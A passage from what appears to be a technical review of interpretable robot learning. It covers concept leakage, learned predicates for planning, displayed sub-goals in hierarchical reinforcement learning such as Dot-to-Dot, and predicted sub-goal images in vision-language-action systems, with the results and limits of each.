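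A model can predict concepts accurately and still leak information through its concept scores. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that leakage is easy to miss because it doesn't lower the model's performance. The paper tests for it by training two simple classifiers to predict the answer, one from the correct concept labels and one from the model's scores. If the second does better, the scores contain useful information that the labels don't.

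ConceptTree could allow leakage because its tree receives soft values and the skill term in its loss rewards any value that helps to pick the right skill, whether or not the named concept is true. Raising λ from 0 to 1 improved the coffee result from 44.0% to 80.4%, using the best tree depth for each setting. On the cola task, performance fell from 95.3% at λ = 0.05 to 73.8% at λ = 0.5, and Wen and colleagues suggest that too much weight on skills can distort the concepts. These results don't establish leakage, because the skill term may also have helped the network to recognise the concepts.

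Many researchers want to eliminate leakage. They argue that a model can't be said to reason in known concepts if its scores contain other information, and that correcting a score may erase that information with unpredictable results. An experiment in *Measuring What Matters* (2026), on classifying pictures of computer-generated robots, supports the second worry. When the concepts came from an automated process, replacing the models' scores with the correct labels lowered accuracy. Replacing them with the models' own answers, rounded to "yes" or "no", lowered it by a similar amount. Since those answers were the models' own, the second drop probably occurred because rounding removed details the models had been relying on.

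Espinosa Zarlenga replies that some leakage is necessary when the list of concepts is incomplete, as it usually is. A model that has to recognise reptiles but has no concept for scales can't do so accurately unless information about scales gets through some other way. The paper calls leakage "benign" if the model still responds correctly to interventions. To encourage this, it proposes training the model to give the right answer when a person has supplied the correct value of every concept.

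The proposal would make a robot easier to correct, but not necessarily easier to predict. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that a user can't fully reconstruct a leaky model's reasoning, and adds that no model can fully explain its predictions if its concepts are incomplete. Leakage still matters for a robot, because the same displayed concepts could lead to different skills. If only rounded values reach a decision tree, a person can work out which skill it will choose, even when the choice is bad because a concept is missing.

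### Planning with predicates

ConceptTree chooses one skill at a time, and each of its trees is for one task. A planner can use predicates, such as On(red, blue), as its named concepts to find whole sequences of skills, including ones for goals that nobody demonstrated.

An operator describes a skill in terms of predicates. Its preconditions are what has to be true before the robot uses the skill, and its effects are what the skill makes true or false. If s is the set of facts that are true now, the planner predicts the next set as

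s′ = (s without the facts made false) plus the facts made true

In simulation, Liang, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *VisualPredicator*, had a robot learn operators for stacking blocks. Suppose the goal is On(red, blue), but a green block is sitting on the red one. With the learned operators, a planner can find this sequence:

| Skill | Preconditions | Made true | Made false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up green | Clear(green), EmptyGripper, On(green, red) | Gripping(green) | EmptyGripper, On(green, red) |
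| Put green on the table | Gripping(green) | EmptyGripper, OnTable(green) | Gripping(green) |
| Pick up red | Clear(red), EmptyGripper, OnTable(red) | Gripping(red) | EmptyGripper, OnTable(red) |
| Stack red on blue | Clear(blue), Gripping(red) | EmptyGripper, On(red, blue) | Gripping(red) |

Clear(red) doesn't appear among the effects because the program derives it from the other facts, counting a block as clear if nothing is on it. The table also shows why the arm reaches for the green block when the goal is to move the red one. The red block has to be clear before the robot can pick it up. This explanation is faithful to the choice of skills, since the planner used that precondition to find the sequence, but it doesn't cover how the gripper moves.

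Engineers used to write predicates and operators by hand. In *VisualPredicator*, a vision-language model proposes predicates as short Python programs, many of which query such a model about the camera image. The robot tries out plans, and the system keeps a small set of predicates that separates the situations where a skill worked from those where it failed. Once enough plans succeed, the system favours predicates that make planning efficient. In one run of a coffee-making task, the robot began with 800 failed plans. After eight rounds it had none, and the system had kept 9 of 46 proposed predicates.

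People can also find mistakes in a learned operator by reading it. If the coffee jug was in the machine before every successful pour, a simple learner will make that a precondition for pouring. The robot will then put the jug back in the machine before filling each cup. Liang and colleagues avoided this by having their learner prefer shorter lists of preconditions.

In a plan built from these operators, only the robot's actions change the world. *ExoPredicator* (Liang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) extends the operators to processes that continue on their own, such as water heating in a kettle.

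### Learning predicates from a few demonstrations

Athalye, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *From Pixels to Predicates*, taught a four-legged Spot robot from video demonstrations filmed from a person's point of view, six of clearing and wiping a table and ten of operating a juicer. A vision-language model generated candidate facts about each demonstration, such as that there were no objects on the table. Their method, pix2pred, replaced the specific objects with variables to make general predicates, often more than 100 per task. It then added one predicate at a time, choosing whichever most improved a score for efficient planning, until the improvement became too small.

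In simulation, the method failed completely when it skipped the selection step and kept every proposed predicate. Letting the vision-language model select the predicates also worsened its results. On the real tasks, which included new rooms, objects and goals, pix2pred found a correct plan in all 15 cleaning trials and 10 of 15 juicer trials. A vision-language model that planned directly, with the same demonstrations in its prompt, succeeded in 11 cleaning trials and 5 juicer trials.

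Pix2pred also relies on a vision-language model to judge whether each predicate is true while the robot is working. All of its failures in the real tasks came from wrong judgments. In *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (December 2025), Wang, Li and colleagues tried to fix this with UniPred, which trains a small network to judge each predicate. A language model proposes only how each skill should affect the predicate. For example, picking something up makes "hand empty" false, putting something down makes it true, and pushing a box leaves it unchanged.

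No one has to label the images. Training penalises the network if its answer changes when a skill should have no effect, or if its answer is wrong before or after a skill that should change it. If the network can't satisfy these conditions, the proposed effects are probably wrong, so the language model receives the error as a score and proposes new ones.

Wang and colleagues tested planning from real images of table cleaning and of retrieving objects from clutter, with 20 demonstrations of each. The table lists success rates on tasks outside the training set.

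| Method | Table cleaning | Cluttered retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| UniPred | 92.0% | 98.0% |
| IVNTR with UniPred's selection step | 90.0% | 96.0% |
| Pix2pred, given correct predicates | 33.3% | 18.0% |
| Pix2pred, given correct predicates and some correct truth values | 73.3% | 87.3% |
| Vision-language model with hand-written rules | 11.3% | 30.0% |

Pix2pred improved greatly when the researchers supplied some of the truth values, which supports Athalye and colleagues' diagnosis. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they compared whole systems, including how each processes images, so the gap doesn't show that UniPred invents better predicates. IVNTR, an earlier method that searches for predicates without a language model, did almost as well as UniPred, but in simulation it took three to four times as long to learn. The language model therefore mainly sped up the search.

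The physical robot scored 1 for completing a task on the first attempt, 1/2 on the second, 1/3 on the third and 0 otherwise. UniPred averaged 0.78 for table cleaning and 0.87 for retrieval, compared with 0.87 and 0.95 when a person chose the robot's skills.

### Who should choose the vocabulary

Users find their own words easiest to read, but someone has to supply the labels, and the user may leave out something the robot needs. Wen and colleagues reduced this work by having one model propose the concepts and another label the images, but they still checked each list by hand. They also acknowledge that fixed lists of concepts and skills may not suit more open-ended tasks.

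A language model can easily supply many readable names, but a sensible name doesn't guarantee a reliable predicate. In a simulated task where some blocks were too heavy to lift, *VisualPredicator* generated the predicates IsWood and IsMetal. The vision-language model couldn't classify these materials consistently and also failed with black and white blocks, so the researchers eventually used red and green ones. They also had to supply the predicate for whether the coffee jug was full, because the model couldn't determine this well enough.

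For a person watching the robot, a predicate with the wrong meaning is worse than an occasional wrong value because it is harder to notice. If the display wrongly shows that the jug is full, they can look at the jug and correct the value before the robot pours. But a network for "red block held" might respond to any closed gripper, and it would look correct until the robot picked up something else.

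UniPred lets the data determine what a predicate means, which makes its predicates somewhat harder to read. Some have placeholder names such as P_toy_table_0, which a person has to interpret from the skills that change them. The meaning may still be unclear after that. For example, if the gripper's fingers are apart whenever its hand is empty, the demonstrations can't show whether the network has learned to detect separated fingers or an empty hand.

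*HiMaCon* (2025) learns concepts from recordings without anyone naming them or marking where each stage of a task begins. Its encoder assigns a list of numbers to each moment of a recording and trains on two objectives. In the first, another network uses those numbers to reconstruct hidden camera images or joint readings from the remaining sensors. In the second, a network uses them to predict what the robot will observe at the end of the current stage, which can range from a brief movement to most of the task.

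Learning to predict these concepts made policies more successful. On 90 simulated tasks, one policy's success rate rose from 46.6% to 74.8% and another's from 75.1% to 89.6%. A real robot's success rate at putting cups into containers rose from 53.3% to 73.3% with the objects in new positions, and from 0% to 20% with dividers inside the containers. Moments that shared a sub-goal, as identified by people, had the most similar concepts.

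That similarity might help a person name the concepts afterwards, but *HiMaCon* doesn't use them as a bottleneck. The policy computes an internal representation h, then predicts the concept and the action separately from h. Learning to predict concepts changes h during training, which can improve the actions. Once the robot is running, however, changing the predicted concept would not change how the arm moves.

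## Showing the sub-goal in hierarchical reinforcement learning

Designers can have a robot show its next sub-goal, which doesn't require anyone to name concepts or label anything. For example, before a robot arm pushes a cube, a dot on a screen marks where the cube should go next. The part of the policy that moves the arm receives that same position as an input.

A dot marking the sub-goal can also show the purpose of a single movement. Suppose an arm moves two centimetres to the left. It might be reaching for a cup on the left, or going round a kettle to get to a cup on the right. Highlighting the pixels that influenced the movement wouldn't show which, but a dot over one of the cups would, in time for a person to decide whether to stop the arm. In *Dot-to-Dot*, Beyret and colleagues argue that people and robots can work together well only if each understands how the other represents the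 task, and they offer the sub-goal as something a person can understand.

### A policy that chooses the dot and a policy that follows it

Hierarchical reinforcement learning splits a task between policies that work at different levels of detail. In one common design, each low-level policy learns a separate skill and a high-level policy picks which to use. Dot-to-Dot has a single low-level policy, and the high-level policy tells it where to go:

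sg = π₁(o, g) and a = π₀(o, sg)

The high-level policy π₁ takes an observation o and the final goal g, and outputs a sub-goal sg. The low-level policy π₀ takes the observation and the sub-goal, and outputs an action a. It never receives the final goal separately, so the sub-goal is its only information about where the cube should go.

In a pushing task, the observation contains the positions and velocities of the gripper and the cube, which come directly from a simulator instead of a camera. Final goals and sub-goals are both positions for the cube, so a program can draw either as a dot.

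Both policies learn with Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients (DDPG), a method for actions that are continuous numbers. DDPG trains an actor μ, which chooses an action, and a critic Q, which estimates the total reward that will follow. After an action a in state s leads to a reward r and a new state s′, training moves the critic's estimate Q(s, a) towards

r + γQ(s′, μ(s′))

where γ is the discount factor. It then adjusts the actor so that its actions score higher with the critic. For the low-level policy, s includes the sub-goal. For the high-level policy, s includes the final goal, and the "action" is the choice of a sub-goal.

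### Learning from failed attempts

DDPG learns poorly when the only reward is for reaching the goal. An untrained arm almost never pushes a cube to the right place, so nearly every attempt gets the same reward and the critic cannot learn to distinguish good pushes from bad ones. Hindsight experience replay (HER), which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017, treats a place the cube did reach as if it had been the goal.

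In this made-up episode, the goal is 30 centimetres to the right of where the cube starts. The reward is 1 if the cube is within a centimetre of the goal and 0 otherwise.

| Push | Cube before | Cube after | Reward with the goal at 30 cm | Reward with the goal at 12 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 cm | 4 cm | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 cm | 9 cm | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 cm | 12 cm | 0 | 1 |

The pushes are the same, but moving the goal to 12 centimetres makes the third one a success. The critic can then learn that the first two pushes were useful steps towards that goal. Because the policy takes the goal as an input, practice at reaching 12 centimetres can also help it reach 15 or 20. HER relabels only some of the stored examples, choosing each new goal at random from the positions the cube reached later in the episode.

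Dot-to-Dot also relabels the high-level policy's experience. Suppose the final goal was 40 centimetres away, the high-level policy chose a sub-goal at 20, and the low-level policy got the cube only as far as 15. If training replaces the final goal with 15, the example shows that choosing 20 got the cube to its goal. From many such examples, the high-level policy learns which sub-goals lead to which results.

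### Training step by step

Nearby positions are easier to reach than distant ones, so training starts with nearby sub-goals. At first, the high-level policy ignores the final goal and chooses a random point close to the cube:

sg = ag + N(0, σ)

Here ag is the cube's current position and N(0, σ) is random noise, with σ setting its typical size. The low-level policy has a fixed number of steps to move the cube to the sub-goal. After those steps, it gets a new sub-goal near the cube's latest position, whether or not it reached the previous one. Missing a sub-goal does no harm because HER can learn from wherever the cube ended up.

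The last sub-goal of every episode is the final goal. Training without this rule was inefficient, which Beyret and colleagues attributed to the robot never attempting the final goal. As training continues, sub-goals that the high-level policy has learned gradually replace the random ones.

### Results on three simulated tasks

In the first task, an arm with its gripper closed pushes a cube to a target point on a table. In the second, the arm can grip the cube, and the target may be in the air. In the third, a Shadow Hand, a robot hand with 24 joints, has to turn a cube to a target orientation. At each step, the policy outputs four numbers for the arm or 20 for the hand.

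Beyret and colleagues trained each method on the two arm tasks with five random seeds. Dot-to-Dot learned slightly more slowly than HER alone on pushing and slightly faster on picking and placing. DDPG without HER solved neither task in the time allowed. The results suggest that using readable sub-goals doesn't slow learning much on tasks like these, but the differences are too small, with only five runs, to show that sub-goals speed it up. For the hand, the researchers showed frames from one episode and no learning curve.

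The example episodes with the arm used one sub-goal, shown as a green dot, before the final goal. The dot appeared roughly halfway between the cube and the goal, and the arm moved the cube to the dot and then to the goal. In the pushing task, the dot lay on the tabletop, although the design allowed the high-level policy to put it in the air or inside the table. Sub-goals in such places earned little reward, so the policy learned to avoid them.

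### Reading the value heatmap

A dot shows only the sub-goal that the policy chose, not the alternatives. To show those too, Beyret and colleagues put the cube and the final goal at opposite corners of the table and divided the tabletop into a grid. For every point on the grid, they calculated the high-level critic's estimate Q(o, sg, g), the total reward it predicts if that point becomes the sub-goal. They plotted these values as a heatmap, with the highest in yellow.

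To read the map, a person needs the range of values as well as the colours. After one epoch (one round of training), the values were so close together that a yellow point was rated barely higher than any other. They were slightly higher near the goal, probably because sub-goals there produced the first successes. After training, the values covered a much wider range, so yellow marked sub-goals that the critic rated clearly higher, and the highest values lay near the middle of the table.

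Beyret and colleagues conclude that the policy learned a notion of distance that accounts for friction and how a pushed block moves. The map is consistent with that, but a policy that had only learned to aim for the midpoint could produce much the same picture. The map covers one arrangement of cube and goal, so it can't separate the two explanations. A better test would be to change the friction or add an obstacle and check whether the yellow area moves.

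The heatmap is also a less direct explanation than the dot because it shows the critic's estimates, while the actor chooses the sub-goal. Training moves the actor's choice towards the point that the critic rates highest but does not guarantee that it gets there, so a display should mark the chosen sub-goal on the map. Pushing is also unusually easy to draw because the cube stays on a flat surface. Lifting the cube would require a three-dimensional map, and a map of the table cannot show the orientation of a cube turning in a hand.

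*Planning with Goal-Conditioned Policies* (2019) adds a time limit to this kind of map. It keeps the robot's current state fixed and plots the value of every possible goal under several time limits. As the time limit shrinks, only nearby goals keep a high value. An operator could see from such a map when a sub-goal is sensible but too far away to reach in the time left.

### What the dot leaves out

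The dot shows where the cube should go, but not why the policy chose that place or how the arm will move. To push a cube to the right, the gripper has to get to its left side, so the arm may begin by moving away from the dot. Someone standing next to the table may care more about the arm's path than about the cube. *GHOST* (2026) partly addresses this by predicting three-dimensional sub-goals for the gripper itself, using colour and depth images from several cameras. It passes them to the low-level policy as a heatmap over the image, which marks a target but doesn't show how good the alternatives are.

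On an empty table, a dot at the halfway point also adds little for a person who can see the cube and the goal. A program with no access to the policy could draw almost the same dot. The display would be more useful where the best route is not obvious, such as when the arm has to push the cube round an obstacle, but none of the three tasks was like that.

Training treats the dot as an instruction rather than a forecast of where the cube will be. The relabelled examples reward the high-level policy for sub-goals that lead to good results, even if the cube never reaches them. If setting a sub-goal at 20 centimetres reliably moves the cube to 15, the policy could learn to set 20 whenever the cube should go to 15. Something close to this happened in the hand's episode. The hand ran out of time before it reached the first sub-goal, but by then it had turned one side of the cube the right way, and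 it went on to reach the final orientation. An operator who sees a missed sub-goal therefore can't assume there is a fault. Beyret and colleagues reasonably count this sub-goal as helpful. They also suggest that future versions could use sub-goals that only point the robot in a direction, which would make the dot an even poorer forecast.

The hand's sub-goals are harder to read than the arm's. Each is an orientation, drawn as a second cube beside the hand, so a person has to compare the rotations of two cubes while the fingers move. The researchers acknowledge that, compared with the arm tasks, it is harder to see that the sub-goals lie on the way to the goal.

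*Explainability in reinforcement learning* (2022), a position paper, says that Dot-to-Dot gives people a sense of security and trust that the robot has learned its policy well. No experiment supports this claim, because Beyret and colleagues did not run a user study. They also left tests on a real robot for future work. A real robot would have to estimate the cube's position from its cameras, and an error in that estimate could put the dot in the wrong place.

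### Pressure to weaken the link

The dot is informative because the low-level policy has no other goal to follow. Researchers who want better performance see this as a weakness. Choi, Lee and Seo (2026), in *Chain-of-Goals Hierarchical Policy for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, point out that when a high-level policy picks the wrong sub-goal, the low-level policy pursues it anyway. In their design, one network generates a chain of sub-goals, starting with the one farthest from the robot, and then the action. The final goal remains an input at every step.

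This method beat strong alternatives on simulated navigation and manipulation tasks. A person could also learn more from a chain of sub-goals than from a single dot, since the chain covers more of the route. But the network can use the final goal to compensate for a bad sub-goal, so a person who sees one can't be sure the robot will follow it. In Dot-to-Dot, a bad sub-goal would be more dangerous, but its effect would be easier to predict.

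*VaDar* (2026) reports an experiment that removed the sub-goal from the policy's input. The critic still used sub-goals to judge actions during training, but the policy chose actions from the current state alone. On Tool-Hang, a simulated manipulation task, this made learning smoother and raised the final success rate. The researchers suspect that the original policy had trouble when one sub-goal gave way to the next. After the change, a screen could still show a sub-goal, but the policy would no longer use it as an input when choosing actions. The result comes from one task, with a program that always signalled correctly when to move to the next sub-goal, so it doesn't show that removing sub-goals helps in general.

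### Sub-goals that nobody can draw directly

Dot-to-Dot's designers decided in advance that a sub-goal would be a position or an orientation. When a robot has only camera images, it may have no such measurement to use, and many methods learn their own space of sub-goals. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) sets out the usual form. A function φ compresses each state into a list of numbers, the high-level policy outputs a target list g, and the low-level policy earns the reward

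−‖φ(s′) − g‖²

for arriving in state s′. The reward is highest, at zero, when the compressed state matches the target exactly. If φ simply picks out the cube's coordinates, a program can draw g as a dot. If φ is a learned network, g is a point in a latent space and its numbers need not correspond to anything a person could point to.

Researchers can still plot these points. *Incorporating Spatial Information into Goal-Conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Graph Representations* (2025) projects its latent sub-goals into two dimensions with three standard techniques and marks the final goal with a green star. In the plots, the sub-goals are connected in a similar way to the states they represent. This helps researchers check the training, but a bystander watching a point move towards the star learns nothing about where the arm will go next.

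Another way to interpret a latent sub-goal is to observe what the low-level policy does with it. *Learning Multi-Timescale Abstractions for Hierarchical Combinatorial Planning* (2026) did this for problems on networks of connected points, including a problem about spreading influence. One sub-goal led the policy to the large central hubs, and another led it to a tightly connected group of smaller points. A person could reasonably name these strategies, but the researchers stress that the sub-goals are learned abstractions, not a designed vocabulary. Some methods translate latent sub-goals back into images. *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lee and colleagues, 2022) does this with a world model.

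### Sub-goals in words

Words can describe sub-goals that a dot can't, such as picking up an object before opening a door. Saulières found 20 hierarchical methods relevant to explanation, 12 of them designed to be interpretable. Researchers originally developed hierarchical learning to make policies more successful, so readability was often a by-product.

In one of the 12, which Shu, Xiong and Socher published in 2018, an agent in a Minecraft game has low-level policies with descriptions such as "get object" and "put object". For a new task, the agent either uses one of these policies or learns another. A separate model learns the order the policies must follow, such as getting an object before putting it somewhere. A person who reads "get object" can therefore often guess the next step.

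A 2019 method by Jiang and colleagues uses whole sentences as sub-goals. The low-level policy earns a reward when it makes the sentence true. Saulières notes that this reward depends on a function, assumed to be known, that checks whether the sentence is true. In a simulator, the function can read every object's position, but on a real robot somebody would have to build it, and a faulty one would train the policy to do something other than what the sentence describes.

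In *Towards an Interpretable Hierarchical Agent Framework using Semantic Goals*, Prakash, Waytowich and colleagues (2022) build sub-goals from predicates about position and touch. Their method outperformed the alternatives they tried on a robot block-manipulation task. They argue that such sub-goals make it easier for an expert to supervise the robot and step in. As with the predicates that planners use, somebody has to provide a reliable way to tell whether each predicate is true.

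*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, concludes that sub-goals in words are easier for people to correct, while positions are easier to verify. If a screen shows "get the cup" and there are two cups on the table, the operator can't know which one the robot will take, but can tell it to get the plate instead. A dot marking a position identifies the cup but doesn't show whether the robot will lift it or push it aside. A display could show both, provided the low-level policy receives both as inputs.

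### Testing whether people can read sub-goals

Few researchers have checked whether sub-goals help people. Saulières counted 238 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, of which only 55 included a user study. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, still lists interpretable sub-goals as an opportunity for research. It notes that some current methods reveal little about why they select particular states as sub-goals or how those states steer the policy.

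Some of the best evidence comes from a method that isn't hierarchical. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu, 2022) takes a trained policy and looks for "strategic states", which many of the policy's likely paths pass through. In a grid of four rooms, these were the doorways. Participants then saw explanations of a policy for a small version of Pac-Man and had to say whether it was trained to eat the food or hunt the ghost.

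After removing five likely duplicates, the researchers had 32 responses, from people with technical backgrounds. Participants were significantly more accurate (p = 0.01) with strategic states than with an explanation that grouped situations by the policy's action. They marked fewer than 5% of the strategic-state explanations as unclear, compared with more than 25% of the others. This supports the idea that people understand behaviour more easily through intermediate goals than through rules for single actions. But choosing between two known purposes is much easier than predicting what a robot arm will do, and the Pac-Man policies did not use the strategic states as inputs.

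Some user studies of hierarchical agents measure something other than readability. In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026), participants watched videos of agents trained with and without hierarchical rewards and judged how well the behaviour matched a written specification. An agent could score well even if nobody could tell what its current sub-goal was.

*HiBRIDGE* (2026) describes a more direct comparison, for a robot that talks with groups of people. One version of its network chooses what kind of remark to make and whom to address in a single decision. The other makes a series of smaller decisions, such as whether to take the initiative, whether to ask a question and whether to address the whole group. GPT-5.4 uses the same instructions to explain each version's decisions, which is meant to isolate the effect of showing the intermediate steps. However, the explanations are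 based on decision trees that imitate the network, so they may not reflect how it actually decides. The network also learns from recorded conversations rather than by trial and error.

*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests asking people what an agent's goal is for its next few actions. With Dot-to-Dot, the screen would already show that goal as a dot, so a participant could answer correctly by pointing at it. The paper also proposes asking people to predict the next several actions. In the pushing task, this would show whether someone who sees the dot to the right of the cube expects the gripper to go to the left first.

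## Sub-goals shown as predicted images

A picture can show sub-goals that a dot can't, such as what a neatly folded shirt looks like or how a gripper should hold a fridge door handle, though a dot can mark where a cube should go. In several recent systems, one network generates a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later, and the policy uses that picture as an input when choosing actions. A person can view the same picture on a screen.

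Image sub-goals also suit robots whose only sensors are cameras, because any video of a demonstration contains images of its later stages, which a network can learn to predict.

### An image editor that draws the next step

Networks trained on images and text from the web learn a lot about objects but nothing about how to move a particular robot's joints. SuSIE, the method in *Zero-Shot Robotic Manipulation with Pretrained Image-Editing Diffusion Models* (2023), therefore divides the task between two models. An image-editing model, which alters a photograph to match a written request, takes the camera image and the instruction and generates an image of the next sub-goal. A low-level policy then tries to produce the scene in that image.

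The image editor and the policy can learn from different data. The editor trains on videos with written descriptions, including videos with no robot in them. The policy trains on robot recordings, which don't need descriptions because the policy's goal is a picture.

### How π0.7 makes its pictures

In April 2026 the company Physical Intelligence used the same idea in a much larger system. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a VLA with about 5 billion parameters. Its prompt can include the overall task, the current subtask, the desired speed and quality, and up to three sub-goal pictures, one for the front camera and the others for the cameras on the robot's wrists. The front view usually best shows where objects should end up, and the wrist views usually best show how the gripper should hold them.

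A separate world model draws the pictures. Ai and colleagues built it from BAGEL, an existing 14-billion-parameter model that can interpret, edit and generate images. They divided demonstrations into segments and labelled each one with a subtask, such as "open the fridge door". For any moment t in a segment, the world model learns to draw what the cameras recorded at the segment's end:

g*ₜ = o at time t_end

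Here g* is the target picture and o is the camera view. The world model receives the view at time t, the subtask and the information about speed and quality. Ai and colleagues used only segments with especially good labels, because errors in a segment's start or end made the pictures much worse. They also added first-person videos filmed by people, and general video and image-editing data, to preserve what BAGEL had learned from the web.

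The policy trained on a wider range of pictures than the world model did. Suppose a segment runs from second 3 to second 12 of a recording, and a training example comes from second 5. The world model's target is always the view at second 12. A real sub-goal picture for the policy comes from second 12 a quarter of the time, and otherwise from a random moment between seconds 5 and 9. The researchers also gave the policy many pictures generated by the world model, so it would learn to cope with their flaws.

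Only a quarter of the policy's training examples included a sub-goal picture. With a picture, the policy mostly has to work out which movement leads from the current image to the sub-goal, and it learns this quickly. The researchers left out the written subtask in 30% of the examples with a picture, so the trained policy can work from words, pictures or both.

While the robot runs, a person or another network gives the subtask to both the world model and the policy. The world model turns random noise into pictures in 25 steps, which takes 1.25 seconds on four powerful graphics processors. It makes new pictures when the subtask changes or four seconds have passed. The robot keeps moving while the model makes them, so the picture it is using may be based on a view of the scene more than five seconds old.

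A person can change the predicted image by changing the instruction. Ai and colleagues coached the robot through unfamiliar tasks, such as loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, with instructions like "open the air fryer". The robot did better with sub-goal images than without them. They then used the instructions to train a network to supply the subtasks, and the robot did roughly as well with this network as it had with a live coach.

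### What the pictures add to instruction following

The sub-goal pictures made the most difference when an instruction went against the robot's training data. The recordings included moving food from the fridge to the microwave, but never the reverse. When Ai and colleagues asked for the reverse, the pictures were critical to success. The scene strongly cued the familiar movement, as the tablecloth did in the banana and watermelon experiment, but a picture of the food in the fridge gave the policy a visual cue for the requested movement.

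Pictures also helped the robot follow unusual requests, such as one to pick up the object the speaker would use to eat soup. The world model could use its web training to work out that this meant the spoon. On short unfamiliar tasks, such as spinning a desk fan, the robot did about as well with words as with pictures.

Ai and colleagues also tested shirt folding on a pair of industrial arms for which the training data included no laundry. Sub-goal images significantly improved the results. With these images, the robot completed 85.6% of the task on average and succeeded in 80% of attempts. Ten expert operators, who were also new to folding shirts with these arms, completed 90.9% of the task by remote control and succeeded in 80.6% of attempts.

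All of these experiments tested the pictures as an aid to control. None tested whether seeing the pictures helped people predict or correct the robot, and the ten operators only provided a comparison for the robot's folding. The world model is also almost three times as large as the policy, so some of the improvement may come from adding a bigger network rather than from using pictures.

### One network that draws and acts

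Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *CoT-VLA*, had a single 7-billion-parameter network do both jobs. It first predicts an image ŝ of the scene n frames ahead, and then a short sequence of actions to get there:

ŝₜ₊ₙ ~ P(sₜ₊ₙ | sₜ, ℓ)

{aₜ, …, aₜ₊ₘ} ~ P(aₜ, …, aₜ₊ₘ | sₜ, ℓ, ŝₜ₊ₙ)

Here sₜ is the current image, ℓ is the instruction and the a's are actions. The first step can be trained on videos of people in kitchens, because it doesn't require a record of the motor commands behind each movement. The second step needs robot recordings. After carrying out the actions, the robot takes a new camera image and repeats both steps.

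On a real robot arm, the researchers compared this system with SuSIE and with OpenVLA, which predicts no images. The table shows success rates over ten trials per task, with partial credit.

| Task | SuSIE | OpenVLA | CoT-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put an aubergine in a pot on a cluttered table | 30% | 75% | 65% |
| Put a carrot on a plate at varying heights | 10% | 45% | 60% |
| Take purple grapes out of a pot | 20% | 40% | 50% |
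| Put the named object, an aubergine or a red bottle, in a pot | 40% | 75% | 70% |

SuSIE's predicted images looked better than CoT-VLA's, but its robot did worse on every task. A person therefore can't judge how well a robot will perform from how realistic its predicted images are. OpenVLA, which doesn't predict images, beat CoT-VLA on two of the four tasks. Fu and colleagues attribute CoT-VLA's lower scores on those two tasks to failed grasps, which they think were caused by predicting actions in batches rather than by the images.

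Replacing the pictures while leaving the rest of the system alone is a better test of their effect. Fu and colleagues chose two unfamiliar tasks, including moving a spring onion to a book with an apple on its cover, and recorded one demonstration of each. With its own pictures, the robot succeeded in one of five attempts at the first task and none of five at the second. With pictures from the demonstrations, it succeeded three times at the first and twice at the second. The pictures seem to affect the actions, although ten attempts per condition is a small sample. Half the attempts still failed with correct pictures, so a good picture doesn't mean the movement will work.

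Among the versions of the network compared in simulation, the one that generated images of its sub-goals performed best. Generating the images made the system about seven times slower on average. Fu and colleagues describe the images as interpretable, but they measured only how well the robot performed.

### A storyboard of words and pictures

A single picture shows the next step but not the order of the steps after it. Liu, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking in Text and Images*, published in May, had a network produce a storyboard of the whole task before the robot moved. The storyboard, which they call a trace, alternates captions c with pictures k:

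z = [(c₁, k₁), (c₂, k₂), …, (c_N, k_N)]

One task is to put a white mug on a plate and a chocolate pudding to the right of the plate. Captions can show that the mug comes first, and pictures can show exactly where each object should end up. Without this trace of captions and pictures, the robot could reach too early for an object that belongs to a later step.

Demonstrations don't ordinarily come with storyboards, so the researchers made them automatically. A program divided each recording into stages based on changes in its visual features. The last frame of each stage became the picture, and a vision-language model wrote the caption. People checked a random sample.

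The researchers trained versions with parts of the trace missing to find out whether the robot needed both words and pictures. They tested these versions on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm that includes a group of longer tasks called LIBERO-Long.

| Trace | Success on LIBERO-Long | Average over all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 68.6% |
| Words only | 62.0% | 78.5% |
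| Pictures only | 68.4% | 83.5% |
| Words and pictures | 92.4% | 95.5% |

Words and pictures together did far better than either alone, which supports the idea that they provide different information. But a readable trace isn't necessary to do well on these tasks, since the model VLA-0 reached 87.6% on LIBERO-Long without one in the same paper's comparison.

The researchers also hid parts of the finished trace while the robot was working. Average success fell from 95.5% to 92.2% with 30% of the text hidden, and to 90.0% with 30% of the pictures hidden. This robustness helps control but makes the trace harder to interpret as an explanation, because the policy also receives the live camera image and the original instruction, and may be able to finish a step without the part of the trace that describes it. The researchers did not try replacing a picture with a wrong one, which would be a stronger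 test than hiding it.

The trace also doesn't mark the current stage. The network learns to use whichever parts of the trace fit the camera image, and Liu, Chi and colleagues acknowledge that this matching isn't perfectly interpretable. A person could read the whole storyboard and still not know which picture the robot was working towards. All the experiments were in simulation and measured control performance.

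### The case for pictures as explanations

A predicted image can show details that a written sub-goal leaves open. "Open the fridge door" could mean pulling the handle from above or from the side, and a predicted view from the wrist camera shows which. An image can also show the right arrangement of sleeves and creases in a folded shirt, which would take many words to describe. People look at photographs every day, so they should need no training to recognise a cup in the wrong place, whereas a heatmap or a position on a latent axis takes some explaining.

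That argument is plausible, but the evidence for these systems is about how well they control robots. SuSIE's stated aim was better control. The later studies measured how often robots succeeded or how far they got through a task, and none had people predict a movement from a picture or stop a robot when the picture was wrong.

Such a test might also show that pictures are harder to use than they seem. A view of the scene four seconds from now may look almost the same as the present one, and the person has to find the difference while the arm is moving. The picture also doesn't mark which differences matter. If the predicted cup is a little to the left of the real one, the person can't tell whether the robot is meant to move it or the image is slightly inaccurate. A caption such as "move the cup to the left" would resolve this.

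### Pictures that are unreachable or badly timed

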